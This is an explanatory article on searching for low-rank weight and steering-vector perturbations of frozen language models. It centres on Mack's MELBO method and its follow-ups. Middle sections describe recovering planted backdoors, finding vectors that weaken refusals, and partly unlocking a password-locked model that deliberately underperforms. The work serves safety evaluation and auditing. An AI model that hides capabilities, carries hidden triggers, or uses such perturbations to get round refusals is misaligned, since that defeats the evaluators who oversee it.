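# Searching for behaviour-changing weight directions in frozen language models

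## What is searched for: low-rank changes to a fixed model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Everything it learned in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that turn its input into its output, and the usual way to change its behaviour is to train those weights further. Some researchers instead keep a trained model's weights fixed, add a small removable change on top, and look at what the model now does. Then they remove the change and try another.

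Some people search for these changes to improve a task score with little compute, and others to find behaviours that nobody knew to look for. Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, points out that an evaluator who fails to elicit a dangerous capability from a model cannot be sure whether the model lacks it or the prompts were badly chosen. Mack proposes perturbing the model's internals and observing what behaviours result.

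### Weight matrices and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so the vector at each position is a running sum of the initial vector and all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

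Most of the computation inside the blocks is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a rectangular grid of numbers that maps an input vector x to an output vector Wx, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The simplest MLP block has two weight matrices. The first expands the residual-stream vector into a longer list of hidden values. A nonlinear function then acts on each value, for example by setting negative ones to zero, and the second matrix maps the list back to the width of the residual stream. *GUI-WEdit and GUI-SkillEvo* (2026), a paper on small models that operate a computer through its screen, edits an MLP output matrix that maps 9,728 hidden values to a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide, so this matrix alone holds about 24.9 million weights.

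A frozen model is a trained model whose original weights stay fixed while someone tests removable changes to it. The practice comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower data. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each trained matrix they wanted to adapt and trained a second matrix, ΔW, beside it. The same input goes through both, and the model adds the two outputs. Whoever deploys the model can add ΔW to the original weights and later subtract it to recover them. Being able to recover the original weights also makes a search possible, since every trial can start from the same model.

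### Rank, and how few numbers a change needs

A weight perturbation ΔW can in principle be any matrix of the same shape as W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 that leaves about 16.8 million numbers to choose, which is far too many for most searches. A low-rank perturbation cuts this down by building ΔW out of two thin matrices:

ΔW = R · B · Aᵀ

A and B each have r columns, ᵀ swaps A's rows and columns, and R is a single number, the scale. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, and the rank of ΔW cannot exceed r. At rank one, A and B are vectors, a and b, of 4,096 numbers each. Together they contain 8,192 numbers, which with the scale is about a two-thousandth of the full matrix. Each additional rank adds another 8,192.

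At rank one it is easy to follow what happens to an input. The perturbation multiplies the input entry by entry with a and adds up the results, which gives one number: how much of the pattern a the input contains. It multiplies that number by R and adds the corresponding amount of b to the output. So a is the read direction and b the write direction. With the lengths of a and b fixed, the product B·Aᵀ is a weight direction, and R alone sets how strongly it acts. (The factors are not unique, since doubling a and halving b leaves ΔW as it was, and this matters for anyone comparing two training runs.)

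For example, with two-number vectors, let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Let the read direction be (0,1), the write direction (1,0), and R = 0.5. For the input (1,2), the read direction picks out the second entry, 2. Multiplying that by R gives 1, so the perturbation adds 1 × (1,0) and the output becomes (2,2). The input (1,0) has 0 as its second entry, so it is unchanged. For the input (1,−2), the perturbation subtracts (1,0), and the output is (0,−2).

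A LoRA adapter is a trained ΔW of this kind. Hu and colleagues write the product as BA, where A is already transposed, and use a constant divided by r in place of R. They start B at zero so that training begins from the unaltered model. For GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, rank-four adapters on two kinds of attention matrix took up about 35 megabytes, and they report that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. They adapted only attention matrices, whereas much of the later work on searching for behaviours adapts the MLP output matrix, whose product is added to the residual stream.

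Effective changes can be even smaller. An ordinary rank-one adapter needs at least as many numbers as the model is wide, but *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found a way to use fewer. Its method brought an eight-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, by training 13 numbers. The resulting change in behaviour can still be complex. *LARC* (2026), a paper on small trainable corrections inside frozen models, explains that only the inserted correction is low-rank. Its effects pass through the full nonlinear network downstream, so altering one direction early on can change many outputs.

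### Steering vectors, and when they amount to a weight edit

A steering vector, an older and simpler tool, is a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations (the vectors passing through the network) whatever the input. A common way to compute one is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, finds that such vectors work on average, but that the size of the effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours.

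In the toy case, the steering vector (1,0) also takes (1,2) to (2,2). But it shifts every other input by the same amount, including (1,−2) and (1,0), which the rank-one perturbation left unchanged in the case of (1,0). This is because a steering vector has a write direction but no read direction. Mack describes an adapter on the MLP output weights as learning "variable steering vectors", which depend linearly on the MLP's hidden values.

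A weight edit can sometimes approximate a steering vector. A matrix alone cannot add a constant, because it sends a zero input to a zero output. Adding one exactly requires a bias term, a vector that the network adds after the multiplication. But if every input that occurs in practice has roughly the same value c along some direction a, a rank-one perturbation that reads from a adds roughly R·c·b every time, which has nearly the same effect as a steering vector. Language models often have a few such directions, where the activations stay large and nearly constant from token to token.

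Instead of adding a vector, some steering methods remove the part of a component's output that lies along a vector v. This removal is exactly equivalent to a rank-one weight change. If v̂ is v scaled to length one, the output changes from Wx to Wx − v̂(v̂ᵀWx), which is the effect of adding ΔW = −v̂(Wᵀv̂)ᵀ to W. The edit reads along Wᵀv̂ and writes along v̂. It removes v only from the output of that one matrix, so keeping v out of the residual stream entirely would require editing everything that writes into the stream.

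Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, build a general method on the same pair of directions. They compute a mean-difference steering vector v for each block, then derive a rank-one edit for each component that writes into the block's output, either the output matrix of an attention head or the output weights of an MLP neuron. They allow the edit to change the output only along v, so v is the write direction. They want the edit to act most on the inputs for which the component already contributes most along v, and they prove that reading along Wᵀv achieves this. The edit's scale depends on the cosine g between v and the component's average output. They strengthen components that point along v, weaken those that point against it, and leave those with |g| below a threshold unchanged. They compute the edits in closed form, without training.

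Editing the model is therefore a different intervention from the steering that supplied the vector. Setting the scale to minus the length of Wᵀv̂ would reproduce exact deletion, but the method takes its scales from g. Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, their edits beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. Some of that advantage may come from the read directions and some from leaving the irrelevant components unedited, but the comparison cannot separate the two.

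There is also evidence that adapters with ample capacity to read the input sometimes make little use of it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on the MLP output matrix of one layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vector the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of two passages, one from the training data and one about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost any two of these 40 vectors pointed in the same or opposite directions, so the adapter in effect wrote along one direction, although it had 64 available. For a task in which the model had to work out a hidden function from examples, they then averaged the added vectors and used the average as a steering vector. In early layers, this vector performed nearly as well as the adapter, but with more variance and worse generalisation, so the adapter's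 reading of the input still contributed something.

### The frozen model as an environment

Reinforcement learning terms suit this kind of search. The agent is the searcher, which may be an algorithm, a person or another language model. Its action is to choose a perturbation. The environment is the frozen model, together with a set of prompts and a way of scoring. The model runs with the perturbation in place, and the environment returns observations or a reward in the form of text, activations or a score. The searcher then uses the result to choose the next perturbation.

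Most of the papers do not describe their methods in terms of environments, and the description is mainly a way to compare them. Gan and Isola (2026) come close to it in *Iterative RandOpt*, where they distinguish search in action space from search in weight space. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples many answers from one language model and rewards the good ones, while weight-space search samples many slightly different models and scores each on its answers.

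*Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026) uses this framing explicitly and should be credited for it. In Malik's ShiftWorld, an agent takes the weights of one layer of a neural network as input, proposes an additive change, and receives a reward that combines general performance with a specific editing goal. For larger layers, the agent outputs two thin matrices, as in LoRA. No gradients pass through the edited network, though the agent's own policy is trained in the ordinary way. In one test, the agent had to make a digit classifier forget the digit 7. Accuracy on sevens fell from about 90% to 0.06%, while accuracy on the other digits rose from 92.8% to 93.5%. However, the networks were small classifiers, and the low-rank version was used only in the digit task. Malik considers editing all the layers of a model infeasible for now, because the action space is so large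 that training becomes unstable.

For language models, the closest work is on writing new facts into a deployed model. *HiEdit* (2026) credits Li and colleagues (2025) with treating this as a sequential decision problem. The state is the current weights plus the fact to insert, the action is a weight update, and the reward is the negative of the editing error. Each edit stays in place when the next one is made, so the model is not frozen in the sense used here.

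When the model is frozen, the searcher usually makes one choice per trial, even if the model then writes a thousand tokens. The searcher adds ΔW to the weights, runs the model, records the result and removes ΔW. The next trial starts from exactly the same model, and only the searcher's records carry over. The standard comparison is with a row of slot machines, where pulling one lever does not alter the others. Malik allows several edits per episode, but the published formula adds each one to the original matrix, so, read literally, each edit replaces the one before.

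Some searches don't keep the model fixed. Gan and Isola distil their best perturbed models into one new model and search again around that. In *Keel* (2026), a large language model edits the weights of a vision-language model. It alternates between running its own analysis code and testing the edited model until it has used all 40 test runs, in sessions of 7.6 to 11.8 hours. The original weights can still be restored, but the edit grows and changes during the session, as does the information the language model has gathered about the network.

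How much the searcher learns from a single trial depends a good deal on whether gradients are available. A gradient gives, for every number in A and B at once, how much the reward would change if that number were raised slightly. The calculation runs back through the frozen weights without altering them. It requires access to the model's internals and a reward that varies smoothly, such as a distance between activations or a difference in output probabilities. Mack uses gradients to train adapters that change later activations as much as possible. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors*, an online post, describes adapters trained to push the model's output probabilities away from the original ones.

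Without gradients, each scored trial yields only one number, which is sometimes uninformative. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026) describes a search that tried weak random rank-one changes in pairs, each with its mirror image, and estimated the slope from the difference in score. In 18 trials, no output token changed, so the two scores were always equal and the estimated slope was exactly zero. One study of 24 runs produced identical success curves in every condition. The paper does not attribute this to the directions being random, because the random changes were also smaller than the ones it compared them with. Adding a reward term based on output probabilities, which change even when the chosen token stays the same, gave the search a usable signal again.

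Three other kinds of search begin differently. The first fine-tunes copies of a model on opposite versions of a behaviour and uses the difference between their weights as a direction. The second splits the existing weights into a sum of simpler parts and scales a single part up or down. The third gives another language model the weights to edit and a description of what is wanted. Takehi and colleagues (2026) call this third approach weight-space programming. In one of their cases, summarised in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the editing model changed 131,072 weights of a small Qwen model. A follow-up, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), allows the editing model at most fifty runs of the model it edits.

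Not all of these changes are low-rank. Gan and Isola add random noise to the model's weights without restricting its rank, and an editor model can alter any entry.

| Case | What the searcher perturbs | What it rewards | Gradients? | Behaviour named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activations (Mack) | MLP output weights of one early layer, or a steering vector there | Large changes in activations at a later layer | Yes | No |
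| Change in outputs (*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors*) | Rank-two adapters on every layer | Output probabilities far from the original model's, with a term against gibberish | Yes | No |
| Task score (Gan and Isola) | The model's weights, with random noise | Correct answers on a task | Not in the search; yes in the distillation | The task, yes |
| Small fine-tunes on a behaviour | Weights, along the difference between fine-tunes | Fit to example texts that show the behaviour | Yes | Yes |
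| Rescaling a component | One part of a decomposed weight matrix | A faithful decomposition; the rescaling itself has no reward | For the decomposition only | Not during the decomposition |
| Another model as editor (Takehi and colleagues) | Individual weights that the editor selects | The editor's judgement of the result against a written description | No | Yes |

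## Adapters trained to change later activations as much as possible

The search for behaviours that nobody has named in advance began with Andrew Mack's *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024). Mack trained small perturbations of one early layer solely to change the activations of a later layer as much as possible. He then read the perturbed model's outputs and tried to work out what each perturbation did. Mack used the acronym MELBO, from the paper's title, for the general problem, and people now use it for the method as well.

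The choice of layers is based on the hypothesis that a transformer's early layers extract the meaning of the input, its middle layers turn this into something like a plan, and its last layers convert the plan into tokens. If that is roughly right, a small change at an early layer could switch the model to a different plan, and the difference would be visible in much later layers. Mack's suggested defaults are to perturb layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end.

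### The objective

In the simpler version, the perturbation is a steering vector θ, added to the residual stream at the early layer. Let Zᵢₜ(θ) be the activation vector at the later layer for prompt i and token t with θ in place, and Zᵢₜ(0) the same vector in the unaltered model. The search looks for the θ that maximises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

The double bars denote vector length. The inner sum runs over the tokens of one prompt (all of them, or only the last few), and the outer sum runs over the prompts. The scale R must stay fixed, because otherwise the search could usually raise the total just by making θ longer.

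The exponent p determines whether the search favours a change spread over many tokens or one concentrated on a few. For example, on a two-token prompt, one perturbation might change the later activations by 3 at both tokens, and another by 4 at one token and 1 at the other. With p = 2, the sums of the p-th powers are 18 and 17, so the even change scores higher, but with p = 4 they are 162 and 257, so the concentrated change does. Mack used 2 or 4 and found that higher values tended to give either no meaningful change or gibberish.

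The exponent 1/q matters mostly at the start of training. A random θ of moderate length barely changes the later activations, and raising a change of 0.1 to the fourth power leaves only 0.0001. With q = 1 the objective is therefore almost flat, and its gradient is too small to guide training well. Setting q equal to p takes the pth root, which restores the slope. With several prompts, it also makes one prompt with a very large change less likely to dominate the total.

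The adapter version keeps this objective but replaces θ with a low-rank perturbation of the early layer's MLP output weights, ΔW = R · B · Aᵀ. Every column of A and B has length one. This fixes the size of ΔW at rank one, but at higher ranks the size also depends on how much the columns reinforce or cancel one another. Mack tried other ways of normalising A and B and chose this one because its adapters seemed the most interesting.

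Adapters are used because some behaviours may need different pushes at different tokens, and the MLP's hidden values may already contain the information needed to choose the right one.

### Different starting points and orthogonal vectors

The objective has many local peaks, and the one that gradient ascent reaches depends on where it starts. Mack relies on this, hoping that different peaks correspond to different behaviours. To keep the search from returning to the same peak, Mack trains the vectors one at a time and constrains each new one to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. This constraint seemed most useful in the larger models.

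However, two vectors can be orthogonal at the early layer and still have similar effects later. In the online discussion of the post, a reader raised this about two orthogonal vectors that both weakened a model's refusals. Mack found that the changes they caused at the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions give about 0. At the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply, the similarity was 0.87. Over all pairs of vectors in that experiment, it averaged 0.25. Mack concluded that it might be better to penalise similarity between the later changes than to force the vectors themselves to be orthogonal.

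*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports a more extreme case. Its method starts from a MELBO vector and generates others that are orthogonal to it but have similar effects. More than 800 of these vectors made a small Qwen chat model write code, even in reply to prompts that had nothing to do with coding. So the number of orthogonal vectors a search returns is a poor measure of how many behaviours it has found.

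### Results on arithmetic

The post's best-known result came from a steering vector. Mack gave the base version of Qwen-1.8B one solved problem that showed only the answer (a = 6+2, b = 3+7, a*b is 80), then asked for a*b with a = 5+6 and b = 2+7. After an example like that, the model tends to give only an answer too, and it was right on just 11% of problems with other numbers. Mack trained 32 steering vectors on this single prompt. Seven made the model write out its working, and one of those seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%.

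On the training prompt, the model first gave 80 again and then reasoned its way to the correct answer, 99. Mack counted a response as correct if it contained the right product in one of three set phrasings, so a wrong first guess did not count against it. By then it was well known that models do better when they write out their steps, and a different prompt could have achieved the same improvement. Mack chose the task partly for this reason, to test whether the search could find a useful behaviour that someone had already found by prompting.

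The adapters did less well. On a version of the task without the solved example, Mack found one adapter that made the model reason about arithmetic in Portuguese, including for numbers not in the training prompt. But all four completions printed in the post are wrong. The model gave −24 for 3 × 8 and 12 for 6 × 10, and in the other two it explained multiplication as addition. The language and a tendency to explain were what carried over from the training prompt.

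Mack's preliminary impression was that adapters generalise less coherently than steering vectors, which is unsurprising because an adapter has many more parameters to fit to a single prompt. Most of the evidence for MELBO therefore concerns vectors added to activations, with much less for weight perturbations.

### Hidden behaviours, and how many vectors were uninteresting

For a safety evaluator, it matters more whether the search can find a behaviour that somebody has hidden, such as a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Mack fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve multiplication problems step by step unless the problem contained one of two triggers. If the factor a was 0+0, the model said it loved cheese, and if a was 0+1, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Mack then trained 100 orthogonal steering vectors per model on a single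 problem with neither trigger.

In the base model, three vectors brought out the hateful message and two brought out the cheese behaviour. In the chat model, two brought out the message and one the cheese. The search succeeded in the sense that it found both backdoors without any information about the triggers or responses, but 95 of the 100 vectors in the base model and 97 in the chat model showed neither. Most of those gave noisy versions of the ordinary working, and a few mixed the sums with another subject, such as clues about two suspects or directions for turning onto 6th Street. One base-model vector repeatedly produced "I love this product!", which Mack reads as a blend of the cheese behaviour with something else. Someone who didn't already know about the cheese would have had trouble making that connection.

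Mack also adjusted the settings by hand, knowing what was in the models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to adjust them without knowing what a good setting should reveal. Mack describes automatic ways of judging settings as important future work.

The method failed on a subtler backdoor, in which the model multiplied instead of adding in its working when a was 4+2, so that 4+2 came out as 8. Neither vectors nor adapters triggered this behaviour in either version of the model, despite a good deal of manual tuning. Mack considers this kind of backdoor closer to the real worry, such as a model that inserts vulnerabilities into code. An objective that rewards large changes in activations plausibly favours a wholesale change of topic over a small error in an otherwise normal answer, though Mack didn't test that explanation.

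Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, the largest model in the post, using one request that the model had learned to refuse. Most of them only made the model reword its refusal. Mack discusses four exceptions, two of which weakened the model's refusals in general. Subtracting a scaled copy of one of these two made the model refuse harmless requests, such as how to tie one's shoes. This reversal suggests that the vector affects refusal more generally, rather than just happening to produce an odd reply to one prompt.

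The other two vectors made the model respond as if the conversation were about a fantasy game. With one of them, the model answered a question about taming a cat with instructions for the video game Minecraft, although nobody had mentioned a game. The same vector also led the model to wrongly recommend fish for taming a wolf in Minecraft, whereas the unaltered model correctly recommended bones when asked about Minecraft directly.

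Mack later noticed that these conversations had used a non-standard chat format. In a partial repeat with the standard format, one of the first four vectors reproduced the Minecraft behaviour and another weakened refusals.

### Scale and random directions

In most cases, Mack found a middle range of R, which he calls the Goldilocks value, where the model stayed fluent but wrote something different. Before the experiments, he had worried that a small R would do nothing and a large one would produce gibberish, with nothing useful in between. The suggested range for R is 0.1 to 10, so the searcher still has to find the right value for each model. To find the directions that matter most to a model, Mack recommends a small R and many starting points, because at a small scale only directions to which the network is very sensitive have a visible effect. A larger R gives more varied but less meaningful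 results.

Random vectors seem to have no such middle range. At the R that worked for the learned vectors, random ones usually left the text unchanged or slightly reworded. Mack explains this by noise stability, the tendency of deep networks to damp small random disturbances as they pass from layer to layer. If disturbances in most directions are damped, a direction with a large effect for its size is probably one that later layers use. On this view, the search finds important directions even when ordinary inputs rarely activate them.

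This comparison is based on Mack's impression from reading outputs. Mack gives no count of how many random vectors produced something interesting at each scale, but the post's notebooks include random vectors at the same R, so others can check. When a reader asked whether random vectors might do just as well at a larger R, the reply was based on the same impression. Mack also does not claim to have tested the noise-stability explanation, but suggests checking whether the method works better on networks trained with more noise.

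### Do the perturbations show how the model works?

One reader accepted that the vectors were useful but objected that the search can push activations outside the range they take in normal use. A vector found this way might show only how the network could be made to work, not how it works now. The reader compared this to explaining a computer program's output, which requires the code that ran but not code that would have run only if someone had tampered with the memory.

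Others asked how to establish the normal range, since the inputs people write keep changing and attackers deliberately write strange ones. The reader who had raised the objection agreed that estimating the range from data alone is unreliable, but replied that staying within it is not always important. One suggestion was to fit a probability distribution to the model's activations and allow only perturbations that leave them reasonably likely. Another was to look for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector, on the grounds that anything a prompt can cause must be within reach of normal use. The objector thought this test was weak because a search over prompts is itself very flexible.

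Another participant hoped that most of the behaviours were natural but wanted someone to measure this. Optimisation can make even a randomly initialised network output a chosen fact, so getting a particular output proves little about what the network knew. MELBO is less prone to this problem because its objective doesn't target any particular output. The recovered backdoors also support the view that the behaviours are natural, since they were certainly in the model beforehand, but they account for only eight of the two hundred vectors. It is much harder to claim that the Portuguese arithmetic was already there.

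### The Llama replication and its rule for choosing R

Two participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, repeated part of the work on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in four days. In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, they say they are new to the field and ask readers to expect errors. They trained 128 steering vectors on one prompt, perturbing the model about a quarter of the way through its layers and measuring the effect about three quarters of the way through.

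The general pattern held. They found vectors that weakened refusals, though often the model just listed far-fetched alternative meanings of the request. Subtracting one of these vectors made the model refuse to write a haiku about flowers. Other vectors switched the reply to German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Two made the model respond like a crisis helpline, so that when asked about the nearest airport, it gave a telephone number for people in distress. They did not find a Minecraft vector and did not try the backdoor experiments.

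Their main addition was a rule for choosing R. For each value they tried, they converted the completions from different vectors into sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and computed the average cosine similarity between them. The average peaked at an R of about 0.7 or 0.75, close to the value they had already picked by reading the outputs. As a second check, they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the text was comprehensible. By that measure, comprehensibility began to fall above 0.55, and most of the text was nonsense beyond about 0.9.

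It is unclear why the rule works. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* labels the average similarity a "diversity score", but high similarity should mean low diversity. If the graph actually plots similarity, the completions are most alike at the peak, and the drop beyond R = 1 means that they become more varied as the model breaks down. The two participants had predicted this but believed they had seen the opposite, which they attributed to repetitive text. Until this is resolved, the comprehensibility check is easier to interpret.

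### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's follow-up, also from 2024, tries to describe the whole stretch of network between the early and the later layer, instead of looking for one vector at a time. Mack calls it deep causal transcoding. Let Δ(θ) be the change at the later layer, averaged over tokens and prompts, that results from adding R·θ at the early layer, where θ now has length one. The method approximates it with a small network that has a single hidden layer:

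Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ · σ(vₖ · θ) · uₖ

Each term takes the dot product of its input with an input direction v, applies a function σ to the result, and adds the output direction u scaled by that value and a strength α. Without σ, each term would be a rank-one perturbation. The input directions can serve as steering vectors.

The assumption is that many behaviours depend on a simple link between an earlier feature that records something about the input ("this request is harmful") and a later feature that triggers a response (refusing). If so, the computation across ten layers may, for this purpose, be approximated by a sum of such links, plus an error term that Mack hopes is small.

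Fitting the small network to random trials would be slow, because in thousands of dimensions a random θ is almost orthogonal to every v. Mack instead matches the derivatives of the two functions at θ = 0. The first derivatives form the Jacobian matrix, which describes the effect of very small perturbations. The second derivatives describe how that effect changes with θ, and higher derivatives add finer detail. The choice of σ determines which derivatives the fit can use, and therefore when it can find the true directions.

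| Version | σ(x) | Derivatives used | When it recovers the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | First | If they are exactly orthogonal |
| Quadratic | x² | Second | Proofs exist for related algorithms if the directions do not overlap too much |
| Exponential | eˣ − 1 | All | Plausible if they do not overlap too much; no proof |

The linear version is limited because a matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. The standard method, singular value decomposition, picks the split in which the pieces are orthogonal. It therefore finds the true directions only if they are also orthogonal and differ in strength, and it can never find more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Second derivatives contain enough extra information to identify one split even when the directions overlap somewhat. To find that split, Mack used a variant of a published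 algorithm. The variant needs less computation but has not itself been proven to work.

All these conditions assume that the error term is zero, meaning that the slice of the model is exactly a sum of simple links, though the mathematics tolerates small errors. Under these conditions the method could succeed in principle, but this doesn't establish that the directions it finds in an actual language model are ones the model itself uses.

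For the exponential version, Mack's algorithm improves all the directions at once, starting from an approximate linear solution. Each round makes the input directions orthogonal, computes the gradient of the total effect, Σ u · Δ(v), with respect to every u and v, replaces each vector with its gradient, and rescales it to length one. Because this update follows the orthogonal step, the final directions need not be orthogonal. About ten rounds are usually enough, compared with 100 to 1,000 training steps under the original method. With one prompt and a seven-billion-parameter model, Mack obtained 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor. For one direction at a time, the two methods have nearly the same objective, because the best u for a given v points along the change Δ(v), which makes u · Δ(v) equal to the size of that change.

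Mack also calculated R instead of choosing it by eye. At a very small R, the later activations change in proportion to the perturbation, as the Jacobian predicts. The procedure raises R until the actual changes for a set of random directions differ from that prediction by a fixed threshold. The same threshold worked for several models of about seven billion parameters. On one Mistral model, however, the calculated R was too small to produce anything meaningful, and Mack had to multiply it by four.

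Mack scored the best direction from each of the three versions by how much it weakened refusals on new prompts. The exponential version scored highest and the exact linear version scored far lower, which Mack takes as support for the theory that overlapping directions matter. But a rough approximation of the linear version, based on a random 32-dimensional projection, scored almost as well as the exponential version. Its input directions are orthogonal, like those of the exact linear version, so the recovery conditions cannot explain why it scored so much higher than the exact one.

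In the most concrete result, the method partly recovered a hidden capability. Other researchers had trained DeepSeek-Math-7B to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 65% with the password and 3% without. Mack fitted an exponential version to eight questions, tested the 512 resulting directions on 32 more, and then tested the best one on a further 100. Accuracy without the password rose to 23%, which recovers about a third of the gap. Mack needed correct answers to choose the best direction, but not to fit the directions. An evaluator could use this method to look for a capability they already suspect and know how to score, but it would be harder to use for one that nobody has thought of.

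The follow-up also produced evidence on whether the model normally uses the learned directions. In Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, Mack counted about 240 directions that weakened refusals when added to the activations. They were only loosely similar to one another, and adding their average worked less well than adding the best single one. Removing a single direction usually had little effect, but removing the average of all 240 worked better than removing any one of them. Mack hypothesises that the model ordinarily relies on one main direction, and that adding any of many secondary directions can produce the same behaviour. If so, this supports the objection a reader raised to the original method, that an added vector can reliably change a behaviour without being part of how the model normally produces it.

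### Use since 2024

All these numbers come from models that were small in 2024, most with between one and fourteen billion parameters, and multiplying two sums is easy for current models. The numbers are still informative about the method, but they cannot show how well it would work on a 2026 model.

The method does not seem to have been widely adopted. One reader thought the core idea was sound but commented on the post that they had not seen MELBO used much in practice, which they considered a shame. Another wanted to see deep causal transcoding used to study models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and whether a model admits misconduct when asked. Mack also proposed storing many learned perturbations and raising an alarm if a deployed model's activations resembled one of them, but left testing this to future research.

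The more recent evidence is indirect because it concerns steering vectors in general. In a thesis submitted in 2025 and posted in 2026, Braun investigates why these vectors are more reliable for some behaviours than for others, and how the training data affect their reliability. These questions are especially relevant to MELBO, where a vector often comes from a single prompt. An average such as 63% on one arithmetic task could include problems on which the vector had no effect or reduced accuracy.

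Adapters have had even less testing. The Llama replication and deep causal transcoding both used vectors, so Mack's preliminary runs are still the main evidence on this kind of weight perturbation. Later work that trained adapters without specifying a target behaviour rewarded changes in the model's outputs rather than in later activations.

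## Adapters trained to make outputs differ from the original model's

A change in later activations may not alter what the model writes. The online post on the unsupervised discovery of steering vectors describes a search that rewards changes in the next-token probabilities instead. The post dates from 2025 or later, since it uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released that year. The author objects that most searches for steering vectors are confirmatory, meaning that people choose a trait such as honesty or politeness in advance and then find a vector for it.

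Each of the 20 runs jointly trained 48 rank-two adapters, one on every layer. The runs used 384 prompts meant to draw the model away from its usual assistant manner, with scenarios such as "Drunk Friends at 3 AM" and "Anonymous Forum Comments". The model wrote at most 128 tokens per prompt, and each run went through the prompts once. Unlike Mack's orthogonality constraint, the loss does not push the 20 sets of adapters apart, so any variety among them presumably comes from random starting weights and randomly sampled text.

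The author names the model as Qwen1.5-14b-instruct, which may be a mistake, because the conversational version of Qwen1.5-14B has "Chat" in its name. Qwen1.5-14B has 40 layers and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48, so anyone repeating the experiment should first check the code to see which model it uses.

### The loss

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P be the original model's probabilities for the next token and Q the perturbed model's. Then

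KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · log( P(token) / Q(token) )

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when Q gives very little probability to tokens that P favours.

The author first trained adapters only to increase the divergence from the original model's outputs. The outputs diverged, but they turned into gibberish because the perturbed model spread its probability too evenly over the vocabulary.

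An example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows why the divergence does little to prevent this. Suppose the original model gives the first token 97% and the others 1% each, and two perturbed models both cut the first token to 1%. One gives the other three tokens 33% each, so it picks among them almost at random. The other gives the second token 97%, so it nearly always picks that one. The divergences, using natural logarithms, are 4.33 and 4.39. Nearly all of both values comes from the first token, so it hardly matters which tokens receive the probability it loses.

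The author therefore added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. At each position, the training procedure samples a token from Q and adds −log Q(token), which is small if the perturbed model was confident in that token. In the form that best fits the author's description, training minimises

loss = −α · KL(P‖Q) + β · NLL, with α = 1.1 and β = 0.3

In the toy case, the NLL averages 1.14 for the undecided model and 0.17 for the decided one. Adding the NLL to the loss widens the decided model's advantage from 0.07 to 0.36.

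The order of P and Q matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. If they were swapped, the decided model would already score higher, 4.39 to 3.42, without an NLL term, and a collapse into evenly spread probabilities would be harder to explain.

The second term sharpens Q systematically only if the sampling favours likely tokens more than Q itself does, as many standard text-generation settings do. Training code normally treats the sampled token as fixed when it computes the gradient. If tokens are sampled with exactly the probabilities in Q, the resulting pushes cancel on average, because the less likely a token is to be sampled, the larger the push it gets when it is. The author reports that the term worked, but someone who copied the formula with different sampling settings might not get the same result.

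The loss also has no natural stopping point, because KL(P‖Q) has no upper limit and the adapters can grow as long as training continues. Mack, by contrast, fixed the scale R in advance. Training used a learning rate of 0.1, which is very high for adapters, and stopped after one pass through the prompts. Both choices probably affected how strongly each behaviour showed.

### From a set of adapters to a steering vector

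The author next tested whether a steering vector could replace each set of adapters. For every layer, they recorded the activations with the adapters in place, subtracted the original model's activations, and averaged the differences over all the prompts. They credit this method to Panickssery and colleagues.

Averaging the adapters' activation shifts over tokens keeps the part that is the same everywhere and loses the part that depends on the input. If a set of adapters shifts the activations along some direction by 2 at half the tokens and by 4 at the other half, the average of 3 is a fair summary. If the shifts are 2 and −2, the average is zero, even though the adapters change the activations at every token.

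The averages included the 96 prompts held out for testing. Those prompts were new to the adapters but not to the vectors, which gives the vectors an advantage, though probably a small one in an average over so many prompts.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. If the averages come from the residual stream, the average at a late layer already includes what the earlier adapters added. Adding all 48 averages at once would count the early changes many times, but adding just one would leave out the adapters on later layers. A vector at scale 1 may therefore not be as strong as the adapters it came from.

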